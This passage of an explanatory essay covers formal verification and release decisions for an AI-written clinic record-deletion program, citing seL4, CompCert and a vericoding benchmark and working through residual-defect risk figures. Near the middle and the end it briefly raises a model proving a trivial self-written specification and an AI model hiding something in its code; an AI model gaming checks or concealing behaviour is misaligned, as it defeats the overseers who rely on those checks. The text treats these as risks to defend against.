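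When the reviewers send back work they don't understand, they reject some good designs. A clinic that wants a deletion program loses nothing by insisting on a simple one. Yudkowsky would reply that no method people understand can do the tasks he cares about, so a customer who always insists on clarity would never get them done. For those tasks, the record of human review gives no reason to trust an approval.

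### Proofs that a computer checks

A machine-checked proof addresses Wentworth's point that every possible input has to be considered. The author writes the specification in a formal language, along with a proof that the program meets it. A fairly small program then checks each step of the proof. If the checker accepts the proof, the result holds for every input that the specification covers. A proof about all integers would cover the −7 that nobody tried in the clinic's box for extra retention years.

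Formal proof can be worth the effort because it can find defects that testing misses. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a proof that the 8,700 lines of C in the core of an operating system met their specification. Testing had already found 16 defects in the code, and the proof uncovered 144 more. The proof took about 20 person-years, far more than writing the code, which is why few organisations have attempted anything similar. It also holds only if the hardware, the compiler and some low-level code work properly.

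Defects in proved software tend to turn up outside what the proof covers. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on random programs. One of them, CompCert, has a machine-checked proof for most of its work. After about six years of processor time, the researchers had found no case where the proved part produced wrong code, though they found such errors in the other compilers they tested. They did find mistakes in an unproved part of CompCert, and a problem caused by its formal description of one processor, which omitted that a certain field could hold only a 16-bit number.

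Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) reached a similar result in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They found 16 bugs in three proved systems that spread work across several computers. Most were in the unproved code that connected the systems to the outside world, the rest were in the specifications and the proof tools, and none were in the proved protocols. Reviewers of proved software should therefore spend their time on the specification, the list of assumptions and the connecting code.

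The specification needs particular care because a bad one can look reasonable. Suppose the clinic's formal rule is that after the program runs, no record remains with a last visit more than seven years ago. A program that deletes every record satisfies this rule, and so does one that emails the records to a stranger before deleting them. The rule also has to require that the program keep every other record unchanged and send no data anywhere.

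A proof would not necessarily have saved Ariane 5 either. To prove that the conversion never fails, an engineer has to assume a limit on the rocket's horizontal speed, and the proof would have succeeded with Ariane 4's limit. But the proof would have included that assumption in writing, so someone moving the software to a new rocket could have found it.

AI can make these proofs easier to produce. The checking program checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so the clinic can use a proof from a model it doesn't trust. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave AI models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. Success rates were 27%, 44% and 82% in three different proof languages. The tasks were mostly small and those models are now more than a year old, so the rates probably understate what models can do with small programs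 in 2026 and are weak evidence about large ones. As proofs get easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the larger part of the work, and someone at the clinic has to do it. If the model writes the specification too, it can prove something trivial. Reviewers should also check that the proof doesn't assume what it is supposed to show or contain a step marked as skipped.

### Making the release decision

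Whoever decides on a release can take the following steps, preferably after writing down how much risk is acceptable:

1. State the claim. Name the artifact, the setting, the period and the effects that must not occur.
2. Estimate the residual defects, once with a realistic detection rate and once with a pessimistic one.
3. Ask what the worst of them could do before anyone stopped it, and whether people could undo it.
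4. If the risk is too high, make the artifact simpler, test it more, release it in stages or make its effects reversible. If that is not enough, refuse the release.

Suppose the clinic's program has 600 lines and must delete about 20 expired records a night. The manager will accept a 1% chance of permanently losing a current patient's record in the first year. The defect rates and shares below are invented, and a real clinic would use its own.

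The claim might be that at this clinic, with the present records system, the program will not permanently erase the record of anyone who has visited in the past ten years, and that this will hold for one year. It does not cover the two clinics that want copies, and it lapses if somebody replaces the records system.

If programs of this kind have 7 defects per thousand lines, the clinic should expect about 4.2 in 600 lines. A review that finds 60% of them leaves an average of 1.7, and one that finds 40% leaves 2.5. If defects occur at random, the chance that none remain is 19% in the better case and 8% in the worse. Most defects in such a program are harmless, though. If one in ten can delete the wrong record, the chance that at least one of those remains is 15% to 22%.

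The cap on nightly deletions would stop a program that counts from the first visit, but not a defect that wrongly deletes one record a night at each clinic. Over eight years at three clinics, that defect would destroy 8,760 records. The manager should therefore worry more about the slow defect, and the risk is well above 1%.

Simplifying helps most. Suppose the clinic separates the 40 lines that choose and delete records and lets no other code access the records, much as Pvote's author kept his voting program small. At the same defect rate, those lines contain 0.28 defects on average. If half of these are harmful, the chance that a harmful one survives the review falls to between 5% and 8%.

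For testing, the program can run for a month on the real records with deletion switched off, producing a list each night that staff compare with the appointment book. If they find no mistakes in 600 listed records, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 0.5%, because a rate that high would have produced at least one mistake 95% of the time. That is reassuring until one works out that 0.5% of 20 records a night is still a wrong record every ten nights, or 36 a year. The trial also contains no 29 February. Suppose it catches half of the remaining harmful defects:

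| After | If the review finds 60% | If it finds 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing all 600 lines | 15% | 22% |
| Limiting access to 40 lines | 5% | 8% |
| The month's trial | 3% | 4% |

These chances that a harmful defect remains are still higher than the manager accepts. Making deletion reversible reduces the chance of permanent damage. If the clinic keeps deleted records for 90 days, a current patient who visits twice a year on average, at random times, has only a 39% chance of coming in and revealing the missing record within that period. Within a year, the chance is 86%. If the law lets the clinic keep deleted records for a year, the risk of losing one for good falls to about 0.5%, even if the defect affects only one patient.

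That meets the limit, but the calculation assumes that the safeguards fail independently. The program is most likely to mistake current patients for expired ones if they rarely visit, and such patients probably won't come in during the year either. If half of the harmful defects affect only such patients, and 30% of these patients return within the year, the risk is between 1.2% and 1.7%, which is above the limit.

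Staged release wouldn't fix this, because rare visitors would be just as rare at the first clinic. Staged release helps with defects that appear early and visibly in one place. Drexler notes that if many copies report their errors to one developer who fixes them promptly, the chance that any given copy meets a particular error shrinks in proportion to the number of copies. This protection fails when every copy meets the error at once, as Ariane 5's two units did. It also fails when the copies run in different settings, so the clinic with a different records system needs its own trial.

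An easier option for the clinic is to check its billing system, which holds a separate record of patient visits, entered by other people for another purpose. This gives the clinic an independent reference, which new programs usually lack. If the store erases a record only when the billing system also shows no charge in the past ten years, a wrong date in one system alone can't cause a file to be erased. If this check catches two thirds of the remaining cases, the risk falls to about 0.4% to 0.6%, and the manager can release the program at this clinic.

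All of these figures concern honest mistakes. If the manager thinks the AI model might have hidden something, the program should run with no network connection and with access only to the records and the billing dates, whatever the review found.

The same program with the same review might rightly be refused elsewhere. Suppose a software company wants to build it into a product that updates itself overnight at 5,000 clinics, many of which erase deleted records immediately. A 3% chance of a harmful defect would then be a 3% chance of permanently losing records at thousands of clinics before anyone noticed. The company should not release it until the clinics can recover deleted records. Until then, their staff can continue deleting about 20 records a day by hand.
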